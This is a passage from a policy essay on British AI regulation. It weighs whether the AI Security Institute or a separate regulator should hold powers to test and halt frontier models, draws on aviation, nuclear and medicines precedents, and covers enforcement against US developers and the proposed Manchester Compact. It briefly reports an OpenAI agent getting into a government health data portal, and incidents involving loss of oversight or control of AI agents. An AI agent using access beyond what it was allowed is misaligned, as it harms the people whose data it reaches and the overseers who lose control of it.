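| Expertise | The people who ran the test write the order | The regulator needs its own specialists to judge the evidence | Strong on hospitals or banks, weak on the model |
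| Conflicts of interest | AISI judges its own tests | The regulator can challenge the tests | Regulators have other goals to balance against AI safety |
| Speed | Quick once the law is in force | Slow to set up, and each case changes hands | Some powers exist now, but a shared fault needs several regulators |
| Accountability | One body answers for everything | One answers for the evidence, the other for the decision | Each can say that another should have acted |

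AISI is legally part of the Cabinet Office, so an Act that gave it powers would in law give them to a minister, and AISI's staff would act in the minister's name. Unless Parliament also made AISI a separate body, a politician would be legally responsible for every order against a developer.

### What a tester should pass on

A separate regulator protects candour only if the testers don't pass on to it everything they learn. Otherwise, telling AISI something would amount to telling the regulator.

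Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed but doesn't regulate airlines or prosecute anyone, and pilots talk to it partly for that reason. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham and killed 11 men. Sussex Police asked the High Court for the investigators' evidence. The court ordered the branch to hand over cockpit film, but not the pilot's statements to investigators or the results of their tests.

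AI would need a different line between what the tester shares and what it keeps, because the regulator can't do much without the test results. A statute could require AISI to pass on results, logs and any sign of imminent danger. Engineers' explanations, tentative worries and suggestions about where to look could stay with AISI. Although the developer would still have reason to be nervous about a test, it would have less reason to stop its engineers from helping.

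If the two are separate, the regulator may also ignore good evidence. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor. The FAA had the power to order them but accepted a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

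American law now requires the Transportation Department to answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses. An AI statute could include the same rule with a much shorter deadline. If the regulator declined a recommendation from AISI to halt, it would have to publish its reasons within, say, five working days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

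### The Atomic Energy Commission

People who want a regulator separate from the testers could point to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In 1970 and 1971 its contractors in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor's emergency cooling system, and the water failed to reach the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the Commission's own laboratories disputed its safety rules. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear energy to another agency.

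This is good evidence against combining promotion with regulation, but weak evidence on whether to combine testing with regulation. Congress gave the new regulator its own research office so it wouldn't have to depend on the promoters for evidence. The FAA kept a duty to promote aviation for another two decades, until Congress removed it in 1996 after a ValuJet crash in Florida.

AISI does some promotional work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hopes that British expertise in testing will become an export industry, which would give an enforcer based on AISI a reason to keep its customers happy. AISI also speaks alongside ministers. It was one of four bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release for Narayan's October plans. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked AISI in November to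 publish its directors' letter to him on a particular afternoon. This is ordinary for a government research unit, but a developer under investigation could reasonably ask whether such a body had reached its decision independently.

### Agencies that both assess and enforce

Medicines regulators are the best precedent for giving testers legal powers. America's FDA assesses evidence, approves drugs and takes action against companies that break the rules. Britain's medicines agency does the same and, since 2013, has included a laboratory that tests batches of vaccines before manufacturers can supply them. So a state laboratory can work inside a regulator without losing its scientists or its reputation.

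However, combining the jobs creates its own conflict. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Two months later David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told senators that the officials who approved a drug were also responsible for acting against it afterwards. To do that, those officials would have to admit they had made a mistake. AISI avoids this problem now because it doesn't approve models for release. If it had to, it would face the same conflict within a year.

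In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and the European Commission makes the binding decision, for which it normally has up to 67 days. In December 2020 the agency recommended the first Covid-19 vaccine and the Commission authorised it the same day. The handover can therefore take hours when everyone agrees that the matter is urgent, but it may take much longer otherwise.

For AI, the EU put assessment and enforcement together in the Commission and its AI Office. Alerts from the scientific panel and appeals to the General Court provide some outside check. But when the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it also gave it units for promoting AI research and innovation. That is closer to the problem at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Office hasn't yet ordered a developer to withdraw a model, so nobody knows whether the promotional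 work affects its judgement.

The Office also shows the drawback of starting with legal powers, since it gained its enforcement powers before its secure test environments were ready. AISI, by contrast, has years of testing experience but no staff with enforcement experience.

### What a second opinion is worth

One argument for a separate regulator is that a second body can catch the testers' mistakes. How much this helps depends on how quickly it catches them.

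Suppose ten of 100 models are faulty, and the same imperfect test as in the stop-order illustration flags eight of the faulty models and nine of the sound ones. A regulator reviews those 17 results and clears six of the sound models, but also wrongly clears one faulty model. It then halts ten models, of which seven are faulty. Without the review, fewer than half of the halted models would have been faulty.

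The earlier figures were £200 million a week in harm from a faulty model and £30 million a week in costs from any halt. Over 25 weeks, sparing six sound models saves £4.5 billion, while leaving the faulty one on sale costs £4.25 billion more than halting it, so the review is worth £250 million. But if all 17 models stay on sale during the review, each week of it costs about £1.1 billion, and a review longer than about a day and a half does more harm than good.

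These numbers are invented, and a smaller weekly harm would leave far more time for a review. Still, they suggest that a separate regulator should be able to halt a model for a few days on AISI's evidence and examine that evidence while the order is in force. They also suggest that the regulator needs its own specialists, because one that can't spot a flawed test adds delay without improving accuracy.

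A new regulator would take time to start work. Ofcom already existed when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but it could not enforce the first safety duties until 17 months later. Ministers would probably need a senior official outside AISI to sign orders for the first year or two.

### Existing regulators with AISI's help

British governments have preferred to use existing regulators. Twelve regulators enforce the current rules on the security of essential services, each in its own sector, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. They know what happens to patients or passengers when a system fails, and they could start regulating AI at once.

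Financial regulation gives them a way to reach a technology supplier. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if much of the financial system depends on it, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee it jointly. The Treasury recently designated five more suppliers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The oversight covers only the services those companies provide to the financial sector, so it would apply to a model when banks use it but not when a member of the public asks the same model about pathogens.

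The regulators also cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators. The Forum wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, explaining what it expects of the companies selling them. This kind of cooperation helps with products that fall under several regulators, but it gives none of them a new power over the underlying model.

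The main constraint would be AISI's staff time. If each of the twelve regulators asked for four assessments a year, and each assessment took five people six weeks, the work would take 1,440 person-weeks a year. That is about 32 full-time staff, from a technical staff of a little over 100. Many of the requests would concern the same few models, so AISI could share results between regulators, but each regulator would also want to know about its own sector.

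According to Computer Weekly, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, said in 2024 that it was right to work through existing regulators, but that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers. He also worried that they had far less money than the companies they would face. In June 2026 a peer called the arrangement "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal" and asked for a bill covering every sector, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Clark's condition has arguably been met for frontier models, since no existing regulator could have examined the safety of the models involved in the summer's break-ins.

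### The British proposals compared

Four British proposals name a body and give it something to do.

| Proposal | Body | Access | Changes | Stop | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons business committee, November 2026 | New statutory regulator, separate from AISI | Independent evaluators get meaningful access | New assessment, and possible restrictions, after a material change | Pause training or testing, block release, suspend a service | Designated high-risk systems, including during development |
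| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | New statutory AI body | Tests systems before they reach the market | Due diligence duties on developers | Withdraw risky systems | AI in all sectors |
| ControlAI's brief | AISI, as an independent regulator | Oversight of frontier models | Enforcement of safety standards | Depends on the standards | Frontier models |
| Government clause in the cyber bill, October 2026 | Government | Information after certain AI incidents; wider inspection and testing, in one critic's reading | Details left to later regulations | Sanctions for non-compliance, in the same critic's reading | Cyber security of essential services and their suppliers |

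The business committee's plan is the most detailed on powers. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law. It published its report on 18 November, and governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, starts from discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. It makes 20 recommendations, including a ban on using AI to infer emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government's reply was due by 14 November, and none of the recommendations is law.

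Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body covering every sector might lack specialist knowledge, because hospitals and law firms use AI so differently. The objection is strong against a body that oversees every use of AI but much weaker against the business committee's regulator, which would deal with designated high-risk systems and could leave a law firm's ordinary use of AI to the regulators of law firms.

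ControlAI proposed turning AISI into the regulator, as an independent body under its old department. No government has adopted the idea, and the department no longer exists. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to be independent of ministers, but argued that it should stay a technical body rather than become a regulator.

The campaign for strict limits also has a bill before Parliament, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill of September 2026. The government has declined to support this backbench ban, and such bills rarely become law without government help. A ban leaves officials less discretion than a licensing system does, but it would still need testers to decide whether a half-trained model was on its way to superintelligence.

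After the 2024 election, researchers at GovAI proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. A principles-based law sets broad aims, such as keeping the risk of serious misuse low, and lets the regulator work out with each developer what that requires. This suits a technology that changes every few months. But the regulator would have a lot of discretion, so it would need more expertise than one that enforces a checklist, and developers would find it harder to predict when they had broken the law. GovAI's idea could be combined with any of the bodies in the table.

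### Ministers, testers and regulator

The business committee would have ministers decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

The committee's ten gaps fit this division fairly well. Ministers would fill the first by defining unacceptable harms and setting risk thresholds. Seven gaps call mainly for a regulator:

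- access to models
- independent verification of safety claims
- controls on training, internal use and containment
- safety evidence before release
- reporting of incidents
- power to halt a system
- extra safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse

The other two, liability to people who have been harmed and whistleblower protection, need changes to the general law, and courts would do much of the enforcing.

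In Britain, regulators as well as ministers have decided how much risk is acceptable. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive, a regulator, published figures for the risk of death from a nuclear power station that people should have to tolerate. It later applied similar upper limits more widely, at about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. The figures have lasted for decades, partly because engineers can estimate such risks. Nobody can yet calculate a yearly risk of death from a frontier model, so a minister would have to set a limit on what the model can do.

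Suppose ministers decide that no public model may give an untrained person "serious help" in making a pathogen. AISI recruits 200 volunteers for a safe laboratory task that resembles one step of the process, and gives half of them the model. Nine of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 100 without it. The best estimate is that the model raises the success rate by five percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about minus two points to plus 12.

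AISI can report all this without deciding whether the model is too dangerous. The regulator has to decide whether five points is serious help, and what to do about a range of estimates that includes no help at all. If ministers give no further guidance, the regulator will in practice set the acceptable risk, and so will AISI when it chooses how many volunteers to recruit. A better rule would state the size of increase that counts and how sure the regulator must be. It might require a developer to add safeguards if there is at least an even chance that the increase exceeds three points. This trial would trigger that rule, and ministers would have to defend the three-point threshold in Parliament.

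Ministers could set the limit too high because a developer had promised to build a data centre, or lower it after a frightening headline. The committee's answer is that the public should know who sets the limits, on what evidence and how to challenge them. Parliament could help ensure this by requiring ministers to publish AISI's advice alongside each limit, with dangerous details removed.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

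The only one of these plans with government backing is an amendment to a bill on another subject. On 12 October the government said it would explore stronger protection for essential services against AI risks, and a way to learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. A week later the government tabled the amendment, which is meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

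Accounts of the clause differ widely. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith complains that the government introduced these powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving perhaps one day for scrutiny.

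*Cyber security*, Miller's opinion article for the radio station LBC, describes a much smaller power, under which the government can gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, who founded a company that monitors such agents, thinks the clause is too weak because it leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When MPs debated the bill in November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

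Smith and Miller could both be right if the power is broadly worded but can be used only in narrow circumstances, and later regulations will determine much of its scope. Either way, the power belongs to the government, so the clause creates neither an independent regulator nor legal powers for AISI. It usefully gives ministers a first legal means of questioning developers about an incident, but Parliament will have approved it without deciding who should hold such powers in the long run.

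Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out much of the economy. When Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* described the debate, the government was rejecting the single regulator. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers had also called for emergency powers in September, such as an "AI kill switch". The bill had not yet become law at the start of December.

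### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its credits

On 24 October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a biosecurity initiative with £165 million of public money. Of this, £100 million is for the laboratory and £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will help in other ways.

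If the companies provide the full amount, the credits will make up about 55 percent of the initiative's nominal resources. The credits cost the companies less than their nominal value, because developers value them at the price they charge rather than what they spend on computing. But the laboratory would still get more from two developers than from the taxpayer, and AISI tests those same developers, which a future regulator would police.

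The laboratory's job is to watch for pathogens, so accepting the credits is not in itself a conflict of interest. A conflict would arise if its scientists found that a donor's model was helping people make a dangerous organism, because they would have to report on a supplier their own work depended on. Ministers considering a stop order against that model would also know that the order might disrupt a laboratory they had proudly announced.

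How serious this is will depend on the conditions attached to the credits. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, a Polish report, noted that nobody had yet said what those conditions were. A company that can cancel its credits at will has some leverage over the laboratory, even if it never cancels them. Drug companies pay their regulators too, but the law sets the fees and a company owes them whether or not it likes the decision. Ministers could get most of that protection by contract, with a fixed term, no right for the donors to see findings before publication, and no use of the credits by AISI or a future regulator. A levy on large developers would be cleaner, because no single company could withdraw it.

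The people involved also know each other. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the laboratory from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The praise is not improper, and a government that wants expert advice will often have to hire from this small circle. A regulator that made orders worth billions would need firmer rules than a laboratory does, including a waiting period before its senior staff could join a company they had supervised.

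The simplest test of the laboratory's independence is whether it could keep working if a regulator suspended a donor's best model. It could if its scientists had designed their methods to work with several companies' models, including open-weight models run on British computers. That would also protect it from decisions made abroad, such as the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

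## Compelling developers based in another country

A British regulator that held all these powers would still have to use them mostly on American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, but their headquarters, most of their engineers and most of the computers that run their models are in the United States. Australia has the same problem. Such a country can't send inspectors to San Francisco, but it can tax what a foreign company earns locally and decide what it may sell there. Schwab and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that it must govern models built by companies "it cannot license or tax".

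### The right to make a rule and the ability to enforce it

International law distinguishes between making a rule and enforcing it. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* docked in Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch during the collision, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey, holding that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey.

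Parliament may therefore pass a law that covers an American developer, particularly if its models affect people in Britain. Australia, for example, has an obvious interest in the OpenAI agent that, as CNA reported, got into a government health data portal in June 2026, wherever the computers running it were. Collecting a fine is harder because American courts don't generally enforce other countries' penalties, so the regulator needs the company to have assets within its reach.

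A British Act also has to state clearly that it applies abroad, because courts otherwise presume that it doesn't. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office, investigating suspected bribery, handed a demand for documents to an executive of the American engineering company KBR who had flown to London for a meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the office's power to demand documents did not cover those a foreign company held overseas.

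The Online Safety Act avoids that problem by expressly covering services with a significant number of British users, wherever the provider is based. Enforcement is still difficult. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its information requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

### Where a government has leverage

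OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, because they have paying customers, staff and government agreements there. Brazil's dispute with the social network X shows that cutting off a company's market can work where threatening its staff fails. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest X's legal representative because the company would not block certain accounts. X closed its Brazilian office in response. The judge then had internet providers block the network nationwide. X returned in October after it had blocked the accounts, appointed a new representative and paid about $5 million in fines.

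A developer's local subsidiary is useful to a regulator mainly for serving notices and collecting fines. The London office of an American developer may not hold the model, and the parent company can cut off an employee's access in minutes. Google DeepMind is the main exception. The American company Alphabet owns it, but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, so an inspector could learn more there than at a sales office.

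A data centre in Britain might hold a working copy of a model, and a court could order the operator to preserve it. The order would have to come without warning, because a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second, and less time to delete. After moving the model, the developer could serve British customers from Ireland or the United States.

Without a new Act, ministers could refuse to buy any frontier model that AISI had not tested, as long as the condition applied equally to British and foreign suppliers. That would help with products the government wants to buy, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees another source of leverage in Britain's industrial strengths, and notes that an assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI. Developers benefit from skilled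 testers but can also hire them in the United States.

A company can avoid future fines by leaving the country, which limits the threat of even fines based on worldwide turnover. Let *K* be the cost of obeying an order, *F* the expected fine for refusing, and *V* the value to the company of staying in the country. The company obeys only if *K* is smaller than both *F* and *V*, so raising *F* above *V* adds no pressure to obey.

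Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has worldwide sales of £40 billion, so a fine of 10 percent of sales would be £4 billion. Over the next few years, it expects to make £1.2 billion in profit from Britain, and £10 billion from Britain and a group of partner countries together.

| Order | Cost of obeying | Britain acts alone | Britain and partners impose one joint fine |
|---|---|---|---|
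| Give testers access | £5m | Obeys | Obeys |
| Give testers access although Washington objects | £3bn | Leaves Britain | Obeys |
| Halt its best model worldwide | £6bn | Leaves Britain | Pays the fine, unless the partners also threaten to block its products |

Doubling the fine would not change the third column. So Britain, acting alone, can probably enforce an order that is cheap to obey, such as one granting a right of access, but it can't enforce an expensive one against a company that is willing to leave.

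The territory an order covers also affects whether courts will enforce it. In April 2024 Australia's online safety regulator told X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid it from users in Australia, and the regulator asked the Federal Court to make the company hide it worldwide. The court refused, partly because other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order. Australian courts did uphold a fine of A$610,500 on X for failing to answer the same regulator's questions about child abuse material. On this evidence, courts are more likely to enforce a demand for information than an order to change what people in other countries can use.

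### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. A developer based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. This requirement does not apply to free open-source models unless they carry systemic risk.

The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, and keeps a copy for ten years. It must give the AI Office the information needed to show compliance, and the Office can contact the representative instead of the developer. If the representative thinks the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. That could be a useful warning, although the developer chooses and pays the representative.

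The representative required by the AI Act gives the Commission someone in Europe who must respond to its requests, but not necessarily someone it can punish. Data protection law has a similar representative, and in 2021 the High Court in London dismissed a claim against one because it was not liable for the foreign company's breaches. Nobody has tested the point under the AI Act. A representative could be a small firm that does little more than keep documents, so the Commission's main leverage is its power to fine the developer and restrict the model's supply.

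Because the Act is tied to the EU market, a developer that never offers a model there can argue that the Act does not apply to it. That argument would probably fail for a model with two versions, such as the restricted Mythos 5.1 and the publicly sold Fable 5.1. The Commission could argue that the model underlying both is on the market and ask to test it with its protections removed.

Schwab and colleagues cite opposing arguments about whether European rules change what developers do elsewhere. Christoph argues that companies rebuilt their data systems for everyone when the EU regulated privacy because two systems cost more than one, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to Europeans. Iradukunda points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market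 is expensive. Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different duties. A duty to disclose would mostly help the country that imposes it, while a duty to strengthen safeguards would probably help everyone.

### Withdrawal, retaliation and conflicting orders

Companies have carried out threats to withhold products. Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada in August 2023, rather than pay publishers under a new law, and kept it blocked for years. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the government reportedly ordered it to create a way to access encrypted data. Each company removed one feature and kept offering the rest. The laws affected something basic to each company, Meta's costs and Apple's security design. Giving access for testing is a much smaller burden. GovAI also found that no public model was withheld from Britain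 or the EU in early 2026, which suggests that developers tolerate moderate rules.

The American government is a bigger obstacle than the companies. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burden American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. American officials also objected to the Apple order, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had abandoned it, although press reports later described a narrower replacement. A government considering a large fine on an American developer would therefore have to weigh the possible cost to its exporters against the benefit to safety.

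A developer may also receive contradictory instructions from different governments. In August 2025 the chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or data security to satisfy foreign governments, and cited Britain's Online Safety Act as one source of this pressure. A developer that gave AISI a less protected model could face a similar complaint from the American government.

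English courts can order a company to disclose documents even if doing so would break another country's law, and they weigh how likely the company is to be prosecuted there. This approach works when the foreign law is old and unenforced, but it would be much harder on a company under a recent, specific order from its own government not to disclose them.

### What a British statute would have changed in September 2026

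Suppose Parliament had already given AISI a right to test any frontier model on sale in Britain, backed by fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its new models without giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

Assume first that Anthropic simply did not want AISI to test it. AISI would have served a notice on the company and its London office. Anthropic would almost certainly have complied, because it could have done so easily and the alternative was to withdraw Fable 5.1 and lose its British customers. But the wording of the Act would have mattered, because Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 on sale in Britain. An Act that covered only products sold there would have entitled AISI to the guarded Fable 5.1, which it could have bought anyway. To reach Mythos 5.1, the Act would have had to cover the underlying model and every version the developer gives to outsiders.

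Suppose Anthropic was willing and Washington was not. According to Mint, the official who explained the policy to Politico said it applied "because they're American companies". The White House reportedly only made a request, so a British duty would have given Anthropic a legal reason to refuse, or at least to ask for a quick review. Parliament could also have set the timing, for example by barring a British launch until AISI had held the model for 14 days. The American review could then have come first, and British customers would have waited for both.

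Anthropic probably would not have used that excuse. The administration had put the company on a supply chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Other requests suggest how much pressure developers face. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners, the first request of its kind before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The companies also needed approval for their lists of early partners, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

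The US government could also have issued an order, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Giving the model to AISI's British staff without a licence would then have been a crime in the United States. If the British Act made an exception for companies with a reasonable excuse, Anthropic would have had one. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to stop selling in Britain, and AISI still wouldn't have received the model.

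So a statute would have compelled an unwilling company, helped somewhat against an informal American request, and failed against a formal order. British officials suspected an informal request, the case where the statute's benefit is hardest to predict.

A country can overcome another government's refusal, but it needs a lot of leverage. For years China stopped American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if the refusals continued. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported complete access for the first time. The threat worked because Chinese companies badly wanted American investors, and Britain has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States.

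### Partners, recognition, treaties and American law

Acting with other countries raises *V*, the value of the market that a developer would lose. The EU is the obvious partner, because it already has the powers and a far larger market than Britain. Even if their laws differed, Britain and the EU could agree to serve notices on the same day, share the results and refuse to let a developer play one off against the other. Each would have to accept a share of any American retaliation, and a small country might prefer to let the others act.

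National AI institutes already cooperate by sharing knowledge. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes signed a memorandum on sharing information, research and testing methods, and possibly exchanging staff (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Institutes also share practice through an international network, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. In November, Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation on testing, Cyprus Mail reports. None of this obliges a developer to hand over a model, but it would let several regulators rely on one test.

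Mutual recognition goes further, because each country accepts the other's test in place of its own. American and EU drug regulators have relied on each other's factory inspections for most human medicines since 2019, after years of checking each other's methods. If Britain accepted American tests, developers would face one review, and Washington would not have to let foreign testers examine an unreleased model. But Britain would depend on an American centre that was much smaller than AISI and had stopped publishing its research. An agreement would need to give AISI the detailed results and let it retest a model when the results looked wrong.

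A treaty could remove the legal conflict. American law used to bar technology companies from giving the content of users' messages directly to British police, who had to request it through the US government, which often took months. Under an agreement between the two countries, in force since October 2022, British authorities can send orders directly to the companies when investigating serious crimes. A similar agreement could exempt AISI from export controls and bar each government from asking developers to refuse the other's testers. But the US government would have to agree, and either side could later withdraw.

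A wider treaty is less likely. China would have to join for it to cover most frontier developers, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China as moving apart. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, as expecting meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

The last option is to depend on American law. Congress could bind American developers without any of these difficulties. Anthropic called in June for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC. Britain would benefit from safer models without paying for enforcement, but American officials would set the priorities. The review process the administration settled in August applied only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before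 release* (2026), so it left out the open-weight models that anyone in Britain can download. It also gave British officials no right to see the results.

Of these options, a British right of access backed by the EU is the most promising way to deal with a reluctant company, but if the American government itself is reluctant, only an agreement with Washington can solve the problem.

### The Manchester Compact

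Burnham is starting with an international agreement. He wants the G20 group of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street published the proposal's four guardrails after he appeared before MPs. None is currently binding, and each would need national laws to make it so.

| Guardrail | What a country would have to put into law |
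|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A duty to keep working shutdown controls, and a power to order their use |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Reporting duties, information notices and fines |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A right of access for testers, including to models not yet released |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Specific offences or safeguards, since the aim is too broad to enforce by itself |

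The third would matter most to AISI, because its access to new American models was in doubt from early September until mid-October 2026. Burnham still lets the developers decide whether to grant that access. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

Agreements without legal force can lead to binding rules. After the financial crisis, bank regulators meeting in Basel drew up capital requirements, G20 leaders endorsed them in 2010, and most G20 countries then wrote them into national law. But governments had just paid to rescue their banks, and the United States supported the project. The global minimum tax is a less encouraging precedent. More than 130 countries agreed on it in 2021, but in June 2025 the other members of the G7 accepted an exemption for American companies after Congress drafted a retaliatory tax.

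Washington opposes much of what Burnham wants. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports. Before a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September, an official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The meeting produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which concentrates on productivity and growth. Members fully backed its light-touch approach, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026). Burnham will therefore be asking governments to add safeguards a year after they endorsed this approach.

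British officials seem to know this. Politico, as summarised in Greek by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, describes a two-stage plan. Countries would first agree technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. According to the same report, no separate session on AI is expected in Miami, and officials would start detailed talks in the following months.

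King Charles has also promoted the Dumfries House Principles, which call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to Buckingham Palace for the launch on 4 December. The principles are not meant to shape a regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

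The weak point in the British plan is that it puts international agreement first. Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and the government has no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). International guardrails will bind nobody until countries legislate, and Britain would negotiate from a better position if it had its own law to offer as a model. Burnham also said that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. A right of access would not have to wait for the summit, because it would place little burden on developers and Britain has some prospect of enforcing it alone.

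## Statute, royal charter and durability against future governments

A right of access to frontier models is worth little if a later government can easily close the body that uses it. AISI is currently a unit of the Cabinet Office, so a Prime Minister could move, rename or abolish it by announcement. An Act of Parliament, or a royal charter granted by the King on ministers' advice, would make AISI harder to weaken, but a later Parliament could undo either.

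### What governments changed without a vote

Sunak's government launched AISI in November 2023 and said it was putting the earlier taskforce on a "permanent footing", according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The phrase had no legal effect, and fifteen months later Kyle renamed the institute and narrowed its published remit.

On the day Kyle announced the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned against superficial scrutiny in the name of security and argued for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". AISI has since published unwelcome findings about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the worst of these fears hasn't come true, but its freedom to publish them has depended on ministers' goodwill.

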